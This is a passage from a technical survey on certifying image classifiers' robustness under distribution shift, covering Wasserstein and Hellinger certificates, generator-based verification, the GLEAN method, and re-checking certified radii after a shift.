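This bound is concave in d. If the images move by W on average and keep their true labels, average accuracy can therefore fall by at most the value of the bound at d = W. With σ = 0.5 and W = 0.25, the loss is at most 20 points, so an accuracy of 80% on noisy images can't fall below 60%. This holds even if some images move much further than 0.25, as long as the average doesn't. But if every image becomes brighter by 0.1, W is 5.5, and the bound allows accuracy to fall to zero.

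*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (2022) measures distribution shift with the Hellinger distance, which compares how likely each image is under the original and shifted distributions. Its certificate needs only the mean and variance of the model's loss on the original data, so the network's size hardly matters. The paper's synthetic test moved every point by the same vector and included two Wasserstein certificates, one of which requires a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Both became looser as the model grew more complex, and one of the two soon became useless as the shift grew.

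The Hellinger distance suits a change in proportions, such as more trucks and fewer frogs, because the images stay plausible under both distributions. It is of little use when a new camera produces pictures that could not have occurred before, because the distance is at its maximum whether the pictures differ slightly or completely. The Wasserstein distance still distinguishes these cases.

A later certificate covers models that run at many sites. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) bounds how performance varies across a new population of sites. Its bounds held in experiments with artificial shifts that scaled and moved the data.

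All of these guarantees require someone to specify a limit on the size of the shift, but nobody can measure in advance how far next winter's photographs will have shifted. A guarantee about average accuracy also gives no radius for any particular image.

### Certificates for learned image changes

If brightness is too simple a model of the shift, a neural network can learn a better one from examples. The network takes an image and a few settings and returns a changed image, such as the same road sign in snow. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) trains classifiers on images from these learned models of natural variation.

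A verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as one long network and search for generator settings that change the label, rather than for changes to individual pixels. This avoids the problem of scale, because a small change in the settings can correspond to a very large change in pixels. The verifier has to handle S-shaped functions in the combined network, which the methods for ReLU networks don't cover directly. Robey approximates these functions with straight pieces, refines the approximation where it is too loose, and tests this approach on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

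The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator's snow looks different from real snow, the certificate may be correct but not apply to any real photographs. Testing the generator against real images provides evidence that it is good enough but doesn't prove it.

### Certified accuracy in a new domain

*Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness* (Qiao, Yin et al., 2024) measures what happens to ordinary ℓ2 certificates when the test images come from a different domain. One of its datasets, CMNIST, contains red and green digits labelled as either 0 to 4 or 5 to 9. The colour usually matches the label in training, but this relationship is reversed in the test set.

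With randomized smoothing at σ = 0.25, the average certified radius was 0.37 on plain MNIST and 0.07 on CMNIST, with accuracies of 72% and 21%. The two datasets have no common baseline, so these results don't show one model before and after a shift. Misclassified images count as having a radius of zero, so dividing each average radius by the accuracy gives the average for correctly classified images, about 0.51 and 0.33. Most of the difference between the datasets therefore comes from misclassified images, and the rest from smaller radii on correctly classified ones.

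An accuracy of 21% with two labels is much worse than guessing, so the model is predicting from the colour. It could have large radii around its wrong answers, as the bird-and-deer classifier does, but the average certified radius can't show this.

Their own method, GLEAN, tries to base predictions on the digit's shape:

1. An encoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 turns the image into a list of numbers.
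2. During training on several domains, a penalty discourages encodings that would need a different classifier in each domain.
3. The system adds Gaussian noise to the encoding and takes a vote, as in randomized smoothing. Because the encoder never increases distances, the radius for the encoding is also valid for the image.

The table shows certified accuracy in the new domain at σ = 0.12. CelebA contains photographs of faces, with hair colour as the misleading feature, and DomainNet contains images with varied backgrounds.

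| Dataset | Method | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.45 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | Ordinary smoothing | 18.1% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 0.046 |
| | GLEAN | 64.3% | 53.2% | 38.6% | 0.247 |
| CelebA | Ordinary smoothing | 31% | 26% | 17% | 0.122 |
| | GLEAN | 62% | 51% | 38% | 0.233 |
| DomainNet | Ordinary smoothing | 33% | 25% | 19% | 0.122 |
| | GLEAN | 63% | 43% | 23% | 0.209 |

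GLEAN's advantage is large, but the CelebA and DomainNet results are all whole percentages, so they may come from only 100 test images. If so, each could be off by almost ten points. On DomainNet, another smoothing method certified 27% at every radius from 0 to 0.45, beating GLEAN at 0.45. A model that gives nearly every image the same label would produce such a flat curve, so this is probably not useful robustness.

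GLEAN's theory assumes that the causes of the label, such as a digit's shape, determine it in the same way in every domain. Qiao and colleagues prove that two images from different domains with the same encoding get the same label and the same radius, but not that a red 3 and a green 3 have the same encoding. The certificate covers only a small ball around each image, and the evidence that GLEAN works under the shift itself is experimental.

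### Searching again after the shift

The training radius was set during training, so it stays at 8/255 when the inputs are foggy. R(x) depends on the model and the current input, so measuring it for a foggy image takes a new search. A deterministic certificate for that image is as valid as one for a training image. The calibrated guarantees may not hold for foggy images, because they require new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration inputs.

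For BDM, trusting a radius of 8/255 for every input wrongly approves at least 22.5% of the standard images and 31.6% of the shifted ones. An exact check would approve none of these images, but it would flag more inputs after the shift. The operator can see this increase without true labels, so it also works as a warning that the data have changed.

An inexact search may not adapt so well. Xing and colleagues tested TGA-ZSR, another way of fine-tuning CLIP, on 14 datasets outside its fine-tuning data. Average accuracy was 53.28% without an attack and 37.93% under PGD at 1/255, but it fell to 0.07% under AutoAttack at the same size. A check based on PGD would therefore have approved about 71% of the model's correct answers as stable, and almost all of those approvals would have been wrong.

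Even an exact search for the radius doesn't show whether the label is right. Without any attack, BDM mislabels 6.8% of the standard images and 24.0% of the shifted ones, and some of the wrong labels may have large radii. To find out how common these errors are after a shift, the operator needs labelled images from the new source, or at least an indirect estimate such as how often several models agree.
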